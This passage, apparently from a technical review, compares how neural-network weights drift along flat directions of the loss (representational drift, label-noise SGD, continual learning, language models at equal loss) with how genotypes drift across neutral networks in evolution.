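Braun and colleagues showed how arbitrary the representations can be by taking a network that places items in a hierarchy and choosing a solution in which the items' hidden representations formed a picture of an elephant. The outputs were still correct. In the solution with the smallest representation norm, by contrast, items close together in the hierarchy have similar representations. The similarities between representations reflect both the hierarchy and the inputs when the weight norm is minimized instead.

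Keeping the weights small therefore determines how similar the representations of any two inputs are, but not which hidden units carry them. Robustness to random changes in the weights has the same effect, because such changes raise the loss least at solutions with minimum representation norm. Robustness to input noise and good performance on a second dataset do not have this effect. Label-noise SGD should lead to solutions with nearly minimum representation norm, because it lowers the trace of the Hessian, which in this network is the same sum as the representation norm but with different coefficients on its two terms.

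These differences affect anyone who tries to read information from a hidden layer. Braun and colleagues constructed random walks on the solution manifold. At the start of the walk, they fitted a linear decoder, which is a set of weights that predicts the target from hidden activity. The decoder's error rose quickly while the network's own output stayed the same, because the output weights had changed together with the hidden layer and the decoder had not. Rotation alone can cause this. If a signal turns 60 degrees away from the axis a decoder reads, the decoder receives only half of it. SGD did not produce these walks, so we can't infer from them how soon a decoder would fail during real training.

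Braun and colleagues found something similar in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units trained on MNIST. They changed its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images looked like two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Preserving the predicted classes is a looser condition than preserving the exact outputs, but even changes that preserved the exact outputs could remove the class structure from the similarities between representations.

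### Sparser activity and new tasks

Pashakhanloo's analysis starts after any steady flow along the manifold has ended. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak study the flow itself in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* (2024). They propose that noisy training slowly makes activity sparser, so fewer units respond to each input, while performance stays constant. In *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025), van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues likewise suggest that movement on a performance plateau could lead to sparser, more robust representations with larger weights. This kind of change has a direction and an end point, unlike diffusion along rotations. Van der Veldt and colleagues' definition of representational drift covers both, because the changes accumulate instead of reverting.

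Learning something new can also cause drift. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained the image network ResNet-18 on a sequence of classification tasks. After each task they showed it the same held-out images from the first task and recorded its activity. They compared four ways of training:

- **Plain sequential training** learned each new task but soon lost the earlier ones.
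- **Replay**, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training data, retained the old tasks best. The representations of the first task still drifted further with every new task, and faster in later layers than in earlier ones.
- **Learning without Forgetting**, which trains the network to keep its old outputs, retained less than replay, and the representations drifted at an intermediate rate.
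- **Elastic weight consolidation**, which penalizes changes to weights that were important for old tasks, almost froze the representations. It also left the network poor at learning new tasks.

In a recurrent network trained on 18 cognitive tasks with replay, accuracy stayed at 95% or higher on almost every task at every stage, but the correlation between activity patterns over a whole trial fell to 0.59 between the most distant checkpoints. Each unit's average activity was more stable (a correlation of about 0.63) than its time course (about 0.43).

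Si and Qin then combined replay with a penalty that held the first task's representations in place. Accuracy on the first task stayed the same, but the stronger the penalty, the worse the network learned new tasks. Drift may therefore help learning, but the penalty could also have blocked useful weight changes unrelated to drift. The comparison between the four methods is only qualitative, because Si and Qin did not match them for how much they retained or how far their weights moved. In all these experiments, the gradient of a new task's loss moved the weights, so the results show how much a representation can change at constant performance, but not how much SGD noise alone would change it.

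### Recordings from brains

Neuroscientists have observed representational drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish, according to van der Veldt and colleagues. Drift is fastest in the hippocampus and slower in regions close to the senses or to movement. But in bats that fly fixed routes, neural responses to places stay very stable, and some neurons in monkeys prefer the same faces for months.

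Some recordings fit the idea that learning updates drive drift. In the hippocampus, representations change with time alone, but they change faster when an animal visits the same environment repeatedly. In a song area of the zebra finch brain, representations drift during practice but hardly at all when the bird performs a finished song.

The most specific match between model and experiment concerns smell. Schoonover and colleagues (2021) found that representations in the piriform cortex, which processes odours, drift more slowly for familiar odours. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, the representation of a frequent input also drifts more slowly than the others. If that input makes up half of all examples, their formula for large networks puts its diffusion rate at about 46% of the rate for other inputs. The match covers only which representations drift more slowly, not the size of the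 difference, and other models that use synaptic noise also give different inputs different rates.

The effect of ignored inputs is untested in brains. Pashakhanloo found no experiment that had varied them, and suggests smell tasks in which the experimenter controls the number of distracting odours. Elyasaf and colleagues (2024) found that visiting new environments slowed the drift of mice's representations of a familiar one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because the new experience came in a separate context, which Pashakhanloo's models don't cover.

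### Can outputs change on new inputs?

Movement along a symmetric direction can't change any output, however much it changes the hidden layer. Movement along a data-dependent flat direction can change outputs. For example, Braun and colleagues' general solutions can respond in any way to input directions absent from the training data, while least-squares solutions don't respond to them.

An ordinary test can easily fail to detect this kind of change. Braun and colleagues altered the first layer of trained MNIST networks along input directions that were absent from the training images. Error on the test images hardly changed, presumably because they lack those directions too. When random noise was added to the images, the altered networks made more errors than the originals.

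Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, measured how many flat directions remain flat when the data change. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on all 60,000 MNIST training images. For each hidden layer, they computed the weight changes that leave the outputs on 10,000 of those images the same, provided that no unit switches on or off. When they added 10,000 new images, between 93.8% and 99.0% of the flat dimensions remained flat. They also gradually replaced test images with pure noise, or added photographs of house numbers, and almost all of the flat dimensions still remained flat.

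Much of this flatness comes from ReLU units that respond to only some of the images. A unit's incoming weights can change in any way that leaves its output the same on the images that activate it. The result suggests that random movement along most flat directions would barely affect a network's behaviour on new inputs. But the second and third layers have thousands of flat dimensions each, so the few percent that don't stay flat on new inputs still amount to dozens or hundreds. We also can't tell from the count which directions training follows. If noise or the optimizer steadily moves the weights along the exceptions, behaviour can still change a great deal.

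### Test accuracy during very long training

Behaviour changed in the matrix-recovery experiment by Blanc and colleagues, where label noise removed the error on new measurements long after the training error had reached zero. Other long runs have had mixed results.

In "grokking", a network fits its training data early, but its test accuracy rises only much later. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports an example from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose greatly, while the volume of the low-loss region around the weights shrank. A random walk is a poor explanation for this improvement, because it would tend to end up in large regions, which are easier to find. The slope of the loss may still have played a part, since a loss close to zero can fall by a large factor without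 any visible change on a graph.

Training for even longer can undo the gain. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images for 10 million steps, or two million passes through the data, using AdamW without weight decay and starting from weights eight times their usual size. Training accuracy was perfect from about step 100,000, but test accuracy peaked around step one million and then fell to about 50%. The fall was much smaller with weight decay. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost its ability to generalize while its training accuracy stayed perfect.

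But the loss can change while accuracy stays perfect, so the weights may have left the solution manifold or still been moving downhill. The optimizer could also matter, because Adam's steps can remain large when the gradients have almost vanished, whereas SGD would nearly stop. The experiment shows that behaviour can change drastically after a network has learned all its training examples, but it is weak evidence that noise along flat directions caused the change.

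All these cases also involve small datasets, unusual starting weights or artificial tasks, so we can't infer from them how common such changes are in ordinary training.

### Language models at equal loss

A language model can also become more useful while its loss stays the same. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text. They knew the true probability of every word, so they could tell when the loss was close to its minimum. When they continued training after the loss had converged, accuracy on other tasks rose by a further 1.6 percentage points for one type of text and 4.0 for another.

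The Hessian's trace fell over the same period, as the theory of noise-induced flow predicts. Liu and colleagues proved that this flow occurs without added label noise if a model's predictions match the true word probabilities. In that case, the gradient noise never vanishes, and its covariance equals the Hessian. The proof is for SGD, but the experiments used AdamW, which follows a different flow.

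Liu and colleagues measured performance on other tasks by training a new output layer on the model's hidden activity, and in some tests by training the rest of the model too. The gain therefore shows that the representations had become easier to use, not that the model's own predictions had changed. The team did not repeat the pre-training with different seeds. The error bars for one of the long runs cover five repetitions of training the new output layer, and the other long run has none.

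The choice of optimizer can produce a similar difference. *Nexus* (2026) compared two models with 3 billion weights each. The one trained with a new optimizer had a slightly higher pre-training loss (1.528 versus 1.526), but its loss on other tasks was 0.03 lower. This confirms that pre-training loss doesn't determine everything a model can do, although the two models had followed different paths from the start.

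It is less clear whether flatness explains such differences. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on language models fine-tuned for customers' tasks by measuring the trace of the Fisher matrix, which equals the Hessian's trace when a model's predictions match the data. A higher ratio of learning rate to batch size gave a lower trace, as the theory predicts. But among models with the same loss, the trace did not reliably predict which performed better, and models with a lower trace sometimes performed worse.

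## How far do neutral networks of genotypes resemble flat directions of a loss?

Neutral networks resemble the data-dependent flat directions of a loss more closely than its symmetric directions. A genotype is a genetic sequence, and a phenotype is what the sequence produces, such as the shape of a molecule. An evolving population's genotypes can keep changing while its phenotype stays the same, much as a trained network's weights can move along a solution manifold. Both kinds of movement can lead to places where random changes do less harm. But the causes differ, so results about one don't automatically hold for the other. A population reaches these places because members more easily harmed by mutation leave fewer surviving offspring, whereas SGD reaches them because of the slope of the loss beside the manifold.

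### Proteins as words

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, and most of them are probably useless, so it isn't obvious how evolution gets from one useful protein to another. In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, Maynard Smith (1970) compared the problem to a game in which players change a word one letter at a time, and each change has to produce another word. WORD can become GENE through WORE, GORE and GONE. Evolution likewise changes proteins in small steps, and every protein along the way has to work.

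Maynard Smith (1962), in *Limitations of Molecular Evolution*, had already given a condition for such paths to exist. Let f be the fraction of sequences that work and N the number of sequences one mutation away from a given sequence. If fN is greater than 1, the working sequences form a continuous network with a few small islands around it. If fN is less than 1, there are only islands, like the group ALLY, ABLY, ABLE and AXLE in the word game.

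A path continues only if each working sequence has, on average, at least one further working neighbour. Manrubia and Cuesta (2010), in *Neutral networks of genotypes*, apply this to sequences that share one phenotype. A stretch of DNA with 100 letters has 300 single mutants, so a phenotype should have an extended network if more than about 1 in 300 sequences produce it. This threshold applies when these sequences are scattered at random. If similar sequences tend to have similar phenotypes, networks can exist at lower fractions.

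Data-dependent flat directions of a loss come from a comparable surplus, that of weights over the conditions set by the training data.

### Why most changes might be neutral

In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, Kimura (1968) argued that most genetic changes that spread through mammal populations are neutral or nearly so. Comparisons between species suggested that a protein of 100 amino acids changes by one amino acid every 28 million years. Its gene has 300 DNA letters, and a mammal's genome has about 4 billion, enough for 13 million genes of that length. Including mutations that leave the protein unchanged, this gives about 16 million changes in 28 million years, or roughly one every two years. Haldane had estimated that selection could replace only about one gene variant every 300 generations, because each replacement requires many deaths. Kimura concluded that selection could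 not have driven most of the changes.

Kimura's figure is rough because it treats the whole genome as if it coded for proteins. Smerlak (2021) notes in *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* that the balance between neutral and beneficial changes is still under investigation. The existence of extensive neutral change is much less controversial.

A neutral mutation spreads by genetic drift. In a population of M individuals that each mutate with probability μ per generation, an average of Mμ mutants appear in each generation. Each neutral mutant has a 1/M chance of eventually replacing all the others. Neutral mutations therefore take over at a rate of μ times the fraction of mutations that are neutral, which doesn't depend on M. If μ is 0.01 and half of all mutations are neutral, one takes over every 200 generations on average.

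### RNA shapes

Biologists can study whole neutral networks of RNA sequences by computer. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of nucleotides. Some of the nucleotides in the chain pair up, which makes it fold back on itself. The pattern of pairs, called the secondary structure, largely determines what the molecule does, and programs can predict this structure from the sequence. The sequence is the genotype, and the secondary structure is the phenotype.

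*From Sequences to Shapes and Back* (Schuster, Fontana and colleagues, 1994) reported that a few common structures account for a large share of sequences, and that sequences with the same structure are spread throughout sequence space and linked by extensive neutral networks. *Chance and Necessity in Evolution* (Schuster and Fontana) reports that the roughly 1.07 billion sequences of 30 nucleotides made only of G and C fold into 218,820 structures, and that about a tenth of these structures account for 93.4% of the sequences. In chains of 100 nucleotides, 15 mutations are enough on average to reach at least one example of every common structure from any sequence.

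One way to measure how far a neutral network extends is to start at a sequence and take only neutral steps that lead farther away from it, until no such step is left. In an RNA study quoted in the mailing-list post *the things of shape to come*, about 20% of these paths reached a sequence that differed from the first at every position. This secondhand report is weak evidence for the exact percentage, but it agrees with the wide scatter that Schuster and colleagues found.

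Huynen, Stadler and Fontana simulated populations on such networks in *Smoothness within ruggedness* (1996). The populations split into groups that diffused independently through sequence space while keeping the same structure. The number of positions at which two sequences differ corresponds to the squared distance between two sets of weights. In a random walk, this number first grows in proportion to the number of mutations, giving a diffusion exponent of 1, then levels off as mutations hit positions that have already changed.

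A population can therefore lose every one of its original sequences and still keep its phenotype. Schuster and Fontana derive when this happens. Let σ be how many times faster the phenotype replicates than its competitors, Q the probability that a copy has no errors, and λ the fraction of mutations that are neutral. Ignoring mutations back from other phenotypes, the phenotype survives if

σ·(Q + λ(1 − Q)) > 1.

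With σ = 2 and no neutral mutations, the phenotype survives only if more than half of all copies are exact. If 30% of mutations are neutral, 29% exact copies are enough. If more than half of mutations are neutral, the phenotype survives at any mutation rate. Similarly, in the rotating representations of the previous section, the individual responses change completely while the output persists.

### How drift leads to new phenotypes

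Neutral mutations change which phenotypes are one mutation away. In the genetic code, for example, groups of three DNA letters, called codons, specify amino acids, and CGT, CGA and AGA all specify arginine. A single mutation turns AGA into AAA, which specifies lysine, but CGT is three mutations away from any codon for lysine. Drift from CGT through CGA to AGA therefore brings lysine within one mutation while leaving the protein unchanged. It also moves the nearest histidine codon from one mutation away to three.

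In *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999) describe evolution as a search for "portals", rare genotypes on a neutral network from which a mutation leads to a fitter network. They simulated a population of 250 strings of 30 bits, each divided into three blocks of ten. A string's fitness was the number of blocks set correctly. Of the 2^30 possible strings, one had fitness 3 and 3,069 had fitness 2. About 3.14 million had fitness 1, and the rest had fitness 0. The population's best fitness rose at around generations 20, 60 and 170 and stayed constant in between, while the strings kept changing as they drifted towards the next portal.

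Real molecules have similar crossings. Manrubia and Cuesta recount an experiment by Schultes and Bartel (2000) with two ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. One cuts itself and the other joins itself to another piece of RNA. Their sequences were no more alike than chance would predict. Schultes and Bartel changed each sequence step by step, making about 40 changes in all, and found two sequences only two nucleotides apart that could perform the two original functions without a major loss of activity.

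Drift also sped up later adaptation in simulations of these two ribozymes, even though average fitness did not improve during the drift. *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation* reports runs in which populations drifted for up to 1,000 generations before selection for the other ribozyme's function began.

### Where a population ends up

Some genotypes on a neutral network have many neutral neighbours, so most mutations leave their phenotype intact, while others have few. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen worked out how a population is distributed among these genotypes. They assumed that all genotypes on the network are equally fit, that all others are much less fit, and that hardly any mutations lead back onto the network from outside.

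The smallest interesting case is a path of three genotypes. For example, sequences might have three letters, each 0 or 1, with only 000, 001 and 011 surviving. Every sequence has three single mutants. Two of them survive for 001, but only one survives for 000 and one for 011.

In the first case, a single lineage undergoes one random mutation per step. It moves to the mutant genotype if the mutant would survive and otherwise stays where it is. A move from 000 to 001 is as likely as the reverse, as is a move from 001 to 011, so in the long run the lineage spends a third of its time at each of the three genotypes. On average it has (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 4/3 neutral neighbours.

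A large population behaves differently. Suppose it has 100 members at each genotype and 30% of them mutate in each generation. At 000, 70 members don't mutate and 10 mutants arrive from 001, which makes 80. Genotype 011 also ends up with 80. At 001, 70 members don't mutate and 10 mutants arrive from each side, which makes 90. The other 50 mutants have died, most of them offspring of the two end genotypes. When the survivors reproduce to restore the total of 300, there are 96 members at 000, 108 at 001 and 96 at 011.

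The middle's share keeps growing until mutation carries members away from it as fast as selection adds them. With P for the share of the population at each genotype and ρ for the average number of neutral neighbours, the shares stop changing when

ρP₀₀₀ = P₀₀₁, ρP₀₀₁ = P₀₀₀ + P₀₁₁, and ρP₀₁₁ = P₀₀₁.

This gives ρ² = 2, so ρ = √2 ≈ 1.41. The middle holds 41% of the population and each end holds 29%. For any neutral network, ρ is the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of genotypes that a single mutation connects and a 0 for every other pair. In a large population, the result doesn't depend on the mutation rate or on how strong selection is.

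Van Nimwegen and colleagues checked the theorem on 51,028 RNA sequences of 18 nucleotides that fold into the same structure. Each sequence has between 1 and 24 neutral neighbours, 12.0 on average. The table compares three ways of moving over this network and over the path of three. In the second, a walker always steps to a neutral neighbour and never tries a harmful mutation. Its value for RNA follows from the average number of neutral neighbours and the standard deviation of that number, which is 3.4.

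| | Share of time or population at 001 | Neutral neighbours, path of three | Neutral neighbours, RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lineage, random mutations | 33% | 1.33 | 12.0 |
| Walker that takes only neutral steps | 50% | 1.50 | 13.0 |
| Large population | 41% | 1.41 | 15.7 |

In simulations with 10,000 molecules, the average number of neutral neighbours reached 15.7, whether the starting sequence had many or few. This is 31% higher than the average for a population spread evenly over the network. On this network, the population also reaches a much higher average than the walker that takes only neutral steps. The result depends partly on how many neutral neighbours each genotype has, and partly on how many those neighbours have.

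Population size matters because it affects Mμ, the number of mutants per generation. If Mμ is far below 1, each mutation either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so the whole population moves like a single lineage and gains no robustness. In the RNA simulations, average robustness rose with Mμ and reached its full value when Mμ was about 500.

### A test with a protein

In *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) tested the prediction with cytochrome P450, an enzyme that adds oxygen to other molecules. They first let the gene evolve for 16 generations under mild selection, because the original version had been engineered for high activity and was not typical of its neutral network. They then took one of the resulting genes and evolved it further in two ways, with an average of 1.4 DNA mutations per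 gene in each generation. To survive, a mutant had to keep at least 75% of that gene's total activity.

In the first set-up, the population was a single gene. Bloom and colleagues tested one mutant per generation and kept it if it passed; otherwise, they went back to the previous sequence. They ran 22 such lineages for 25 generations. In the second set-up, they tested 435 mutants per generation and pooled all that passed to start the next generation. This population evolved for 15 generations with about 600 mutations in each, roughly the level at which the RNA simulations reached their full value.

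At the end, they mutated the evolved genes again. Of the mutants from the large population, 50% still worked, compared with 39% of those from the single lineages. Proteins from the large population also withstood heat and chemicals better, which probably explains why more of their mutants worked, since a more stable protein can tolerate more destabilizing mutations before it unfolds. From their measurements, Bloom and colleagues estimated ρ at 51% of all possible mutations and the plain average over the network at 35%.

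The experiment had only one large population, so it can't show how much the outcome varies between repetitions. Bloom and colleagues justified this by arguing that a large enough population evolves almost deterministically. They expect the effect in many viruses and some bacteria, but probably not in humans or other multicellular organisms, whose populations produce too few mutants of each protein per generation.

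### Large populations can explore less

The same selection for robustness can confine a population to a small part of its neutral network. Smerlak built the whole network of four-letter English words from Maynard Smith's word game. Its largest connected part has 2,268 words, but 90% of a large population at equilibrium is on 420 of them. SAYS and SEED both have 21 neighbours, but SAYS is 10,000 times as frequent because its neighbours are better connected.

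Smerlak then simulated populations of 1,000 words for 10,000 generations. GENE almost always evolved from WORD, but ARTS rarely evolved from OPUS, because the path between them runs along a narrow ridge of poorly connected words. When ARTS did evolve, it did so within the first few generations, before the population moved to the well-connected core and stayed there. A population of 100 was more likely to find ARTS than one of 1,000.

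This limits the claim that diffusion lets a population search vast areas of genotype space. The claim describes small populations well, but it describes large ones only within a well-connected region. The noise-induced flow of SGD similarly moves weights towards one part of the solution manifold instead of spreading them over all of it.

### A single lineage and a single run

According to the theorem, a single lineage gains no robustness, but a single SGD run can move to flatter regions because it responds differently to harmful changes. When a lineage's mutant dies, the lineage stays at the same genotype, so the failed mutation doesn't affect its later path. SGD accepts a harmful step, and the weights then return to a slightly different point on the manifold.

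The valley L = ½h(y)x² from the account of noise-induced flow allows a direct comparison. Its floor is the line x = 0, and h(y) is the curvature across it. If weights "survive" when their loss is below a small limit ε, the survivors form a strip around the floor of width 2√(2ε/h), which is wider where the valley is flatter.

A single lineage that makes small random steps and rejects those that leave the strip will spend equal time in equal areas, so the time it spends at each y is proportional to 1/√h. If h = 1 + y², it spends 1.41 times as long around y = 0 as around an equally short stretch at y = 1. It favors y = 0 only because the strip is wider there and contains more weight settings. Since this valley has no end, the lineage will eventually spend almost all its time away from y = 0. SGD with label noise, by contrast, moves steadily to y = 0 and then jitters around it.

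Now let a large population diffuse in the same strip, with steps of variance s² in each direction. Members that step outside the strip die. If the strip's width changes only slowly, the death rate at each y is about

π²s²h/(16ε).

The death rate is proportional to the curvature h. Members at y = 0 die half as often as those at y = 1, so their descendants take over and the population gathers around y = 0. In this valley, a large population and a single SGD run with label noise both move towards lower curvature. The population moves because of deaths, and SGD moves because of the way the weights return to the valley floor. The match is less exact with several curved directions, because the death rate is then not proportional to the sum of the curvatures.

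So a single SGD run can resemble a large population more than a single lineage, at least in where it ends up. But a large population gathers at robust genotypes whenever it mutates often enough, whereas where SGD ends up depends on the kind of gradient noise.

### Mutations ignore fitness, gradient noise does not ignore the loss

Copying errors in DNA don't depend on whether the result will be useful, so mutations occur at neutral positions too. A neutral mutation moves the genotype along the neutral network in one step. Gradient noise, however, has no component along a symmetric direction, so SGD can move the weights along that direction only by leaving the manifold and returning.

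This greatly affects the speed of drift. A lineage drifts at a rate proportional to the mutation rate, while the random rotation of representations under SGD takes on the order of 1/η³ steps at learning rate η. Random noise added directly to the weights resembles mutation more closely, and it does spread the weights along symmetric directions, as it did in the two-weight network.

Mutation also continues after a population reaches the highest possible fitness, whereas gradient noise vanishes once a network fits clean labels exactly. The theorem describes what happens to the population after it reaches that fitness.

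Genotypes also differ from weights in that they change in jumps of at least one letter. Neutral networks therefore have no tangent or curvature, and the natural measure of robustness is the fraction of single mutants that survive. Jumps can also separate genotypes with the same phenotype. For example, the RNA structure that van Nimwegen and colleagues studied has six base pairs. Single mutations can turn G–C into A–U through G–U, but they can't reverse a pair without breaking it on the way. The possible sequences therefore fall into 2⁶ = 64 separate sets. Sign flips divide the solutions of a tanh network in much the same way, although RNA sequences in different sets are not exact copies of each other.

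### Which neutral changes open up new functions?

Symmetric directions have no counterpart to the drift from CGT to AGA. Permuting units or rotating a representation leaves every function at the same distance from the weights as before. Rescaling the layers changes these distances, so a step of a given size can have a larger or smaller effect. That may help or hinder later training, as in Kim's experiment with unbalanced attention matrices, but it doesn't make any new function available.

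Even silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged, are not symmetries in the strict sense. A strict symmetry maps one point to another with the same loss, and also maps the points around the first to points around the second with matching losses. The codons CGT and AGA both encode arginine, but single mutations turn them into different sets of amino acids.

Data-dependent flat directions are a better match, because outputs on new inputs can change along them. Similarly, a protein can keep the function that selection tests while its other properties change. A network that has moved along a data-dependent flat direction may learn a new task more easily, just as a population that has drifted may adapt faster to new conditions. The ribozyme simulations measured the benefit of drift by varying only its length. The continual-learning experiments in the previous section don't isolate such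 a benefit in the same way, because new tasks moved the weights.

### How neutral is a random change to the weights?

About half of the random mutants of the large P450 population still worked. Most random changes to a neural network's weights are not neutral in this sense, even when its Hessian is almost entirely flat.

One way to study the loss around trained weights is to draw random weights near them and average the loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined this method on the billion-weight Pythia model. With the standard settings, the draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the draws were held close enough to preserve the predictions, the results depended only on the limit placed on the draws, not on the model. Ji and colleagues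 therefore changed one attention head or one feed-forward block at a time, within a region where the predictions stayed the same.

The standard draws fail partly because they change every weight by several times its own value. Their failure shows that having many flat directions doesn't protect a model from random changes to all its weights at once, but it doesn't show that small random changes do damage.

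The reason is visible in an example that Ji and colleagues use, a loss of (u + v)² with two weights u and v. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount costs nothing. But if u and v change independently, each by a random amount of typical size r, the changes rarely cancel, and the loss rises by 2r² on average. More generally, a small random change of typical size r in every weight raises the loss by about

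½r²·tr(F),

where tr(F) is the sum of all the curvatures in the Fisher matrix. Ji and colleagues measure the loss here by how far the new predictions are from the old ones, and r relative to the typical size of the weights.

Suppose a model has a million weights, and 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1 while all the others are perfectly flat. A random change with r = 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.05, and one with r = 0.1 raises it by about 5. Although 99.9% of the directions are flat, practically every random change raises the loss, because it has a component along each steep direction. A change of the same size confined to the flat directions would leave the loss unchanged.

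A mutation in a gene usually changes one or a few letters out of hundreds, and the change may not affect the gene's function. The corresponding experiment on a neural network would change a few weights at a time and count how often the loss stayed below a threshold. The P450 experiment also used a threshold, counting any mutant with at least 75% of the parent's activity as functional. Without a threshold, "neutral" has a clear meaning for weights only along exactly flat directions.

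The formula also gives a counterpart to mutational robustness. A genotype is robust if a random mutation is likely to leave its phenotype intact, and weights are robust if a random change of a given size raises the loss only a little. For small changes, weights are robust when the trace of the Hessian is low. Label-noise SGD lowers this trace, so it makes weights more robust to small changes, much as selection in a large population makes genotypes more robust to mutation.

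### Evolution as gradient descent

One can also train a network by mutation and selection, without computing gradients. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam et al., 2021) proves that a simple version of this is equivalent to noisy gradient descent if the mutations are small enough. Each step adds a normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to each weight. The algorithm keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL), where a larger β means stricter selection.

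Mutations that raise the loss are slightly less likely to survive, so the average step points downhill. For small mutations it is

−½βσ²·∇L,

which is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of ½βσ². If the network never keeps a harmful mutation, the average step still points straight downhill, but its length is σ/√(2π) however steep the slope is. In either case, the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues also found the correspondence in simulations with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

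Unlike the noise in SGD, the noise in this equivalence is equally strong in all directions and doesn't depend on the data. Along a perfectly flat direction, the network keeps every mutation, so the weights do an ordinary random walk with variance σ² per step. The proof therefore connects evolution with gradient descent where the loss has a slope, but the two can still behave differently where it is flat.

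It also describes one lineage, not a large population. In the valley example, such a lineage would again spend time at each y in proportion to 1/√h, if it had long enough to reach a steady state. The stronger pull towards flat regions in the theorem of van Nimwegen and colleagues would arise only if many networks competed and the survivors replaced those that failed.

One can also use a population to estimate the gradient, by averaging N random mutations from the same starting point and weighting each in proportion to how much it lowers the loss. The average points downhill, with a random error whose variance falls as 1/N, so population size has a similar effect to batch size in SGD. But this error, too, can point along symmetric directions, whereas batch noise cannot.

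Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, showed that another class of evolutionary algorithms is formally equivalent to SGD, but only in certain settings. These algorithms follow a model by Gillespie and Orr in which a population adapts through a series of beneficial mutations. Kucharavy and colleagues use the equivalence to carry ideas about flat minima and transfer learning from one field to the other. Because the model describes adaptation, it has little bearing on drift among equally fit genotypes.

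In the broadest proposal, *Toward a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021), Vanchurin and colleagues describe evolution itself as a learning process that minimizes a loss at several levels of organization at once. They argue that replication and natural selection follow from seven general principles. This gives the two fields a common language, but it doesn't determine how noise is distributed over flat directions, and the movement of weights along those directions depends on that distribution.

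## Which internal features does this movement fix, and which does the loss fix?

The loss fixes what a network computes on its training data, and movement along flat directions fixes part of how the network computes it. In linear networks, gradient noise determines how strongly each layer stretches its signals, regardless of the starting weights, but it doesn't determine how the network rotates those signals among its hidden units. Weight decay pulls the amount of stretching towards different values, so the final weights usually reflect both the noise and the weight decay.

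A two-layer linear network that learns to reproduce its input from noisy labels has features of all four kinds:

| What settles the feature | Example |
|---|---|
| The loss | The product of the two layers, which has to be the identity matrix |
| Weight decay | The rotation that the first layer applies, if training uses weight decay |
| Gradient noise | How strongly the first layer stretches each direction, without weight decay |
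| Nothing; it stays where a random walk left it | The rotation that the first layer applies, without weight decay |

The rotation appears in two rows because changing the training settings can move a feature from one row to another. In the last row, the rotation's value depends on the initial weights and the random path of training, and it stops changing when the learning rate falls to zero.

### Many ways to compute the identity

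Arditi and colleagues built their study on this task. Their network is a residual network, in which each layer adds its output to its input:

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x.

The effective layers are M₁ = I + W₁ and M₂ = I + W₂, where I is the identity matrix. Each input x consists of d independent random numbers with variance 1. Its label is y = x + ε, where the d components of the error ε have variances λ₁ to λ_d that average 1. Every training step uses fresh examples.

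Setting W₁ and W₂ to zero solves the task, because each layer then passes its input on unchanged. Any invertible M₁ works equally well if M₂ is its inverse. With one input, this is the two-weight network from the earlier sections, which noise moves to (1, 1), the zero-weight solution, or to (−1, −1). With more inputs, noise usually moves the network to a solution with nonzero weights.

### The entropic loss

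To predict where, Arditi and colleagues minimize the entropic loss, as Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, call a corrected loss that accounts for finite steps. Suppose gradient flow and a single step of gradient descent both start at θ, where the gradient is g and the Hessian is H. After a time η, gradient flow reaches

θ − ηg + ½η²Hg,

ignoring smaller terms, while the step reaches θ − ηg. The difference can be removed by changing the loss slightly. Since Hg is the gradient of ½‖g‖², gradient flow on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² ends where the step ends, up to an error of order η³. Making the same correction for each batch and averaging over batches gives the entropic loss,

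F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4)·E‖∇ℓ_B(θ)‖²,

where ℓ_B is the loss on a batch. The added part is the entropic term. At a minimum of L the gradient on all the data is zero, so the entropic term measures gradient noise alone. When η is small, the minimum of F is therefore the point on the solution manifold with the least gradient noise.

If label noise is equally strong in all outputs, the entropic term is proportional to the trace of the Hessian along the manifold, and it reproduces the label-noise flow towards low curvature. If the noise is unequal, the least noisy solution differs from the flattest one.

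### Fourth roots of the noise

At any solution of the identity task, the prediction error is exactly ε. On a single example, the gradient is −2(M₂ᵀε)xᵀ for W₁ and −2ε(M₁x)ᵀ for W₂. Averaging their squared lengths and inserting M₂ = M₁⁻¹ gives the entropic term

(ηd/B)·[tr(G) + tr(ΣG⁻¹)], with G = M₁ᵀM₁,

where Σ is the covariance of the label noise and B is the batch size. Suppose the first layer stretches the direction with noise variance λ by a factor s. That direction contributes

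s² + λ/s²

to the bracket, which is smallest when s⁴ = λ. The full calculation sets the derivative with respect to G to zero. This gives G² = Σ, which confirms that no other arrangement does better. The stretches are the singular values of M₁, so they should equal the fourth roots of the noise variances.

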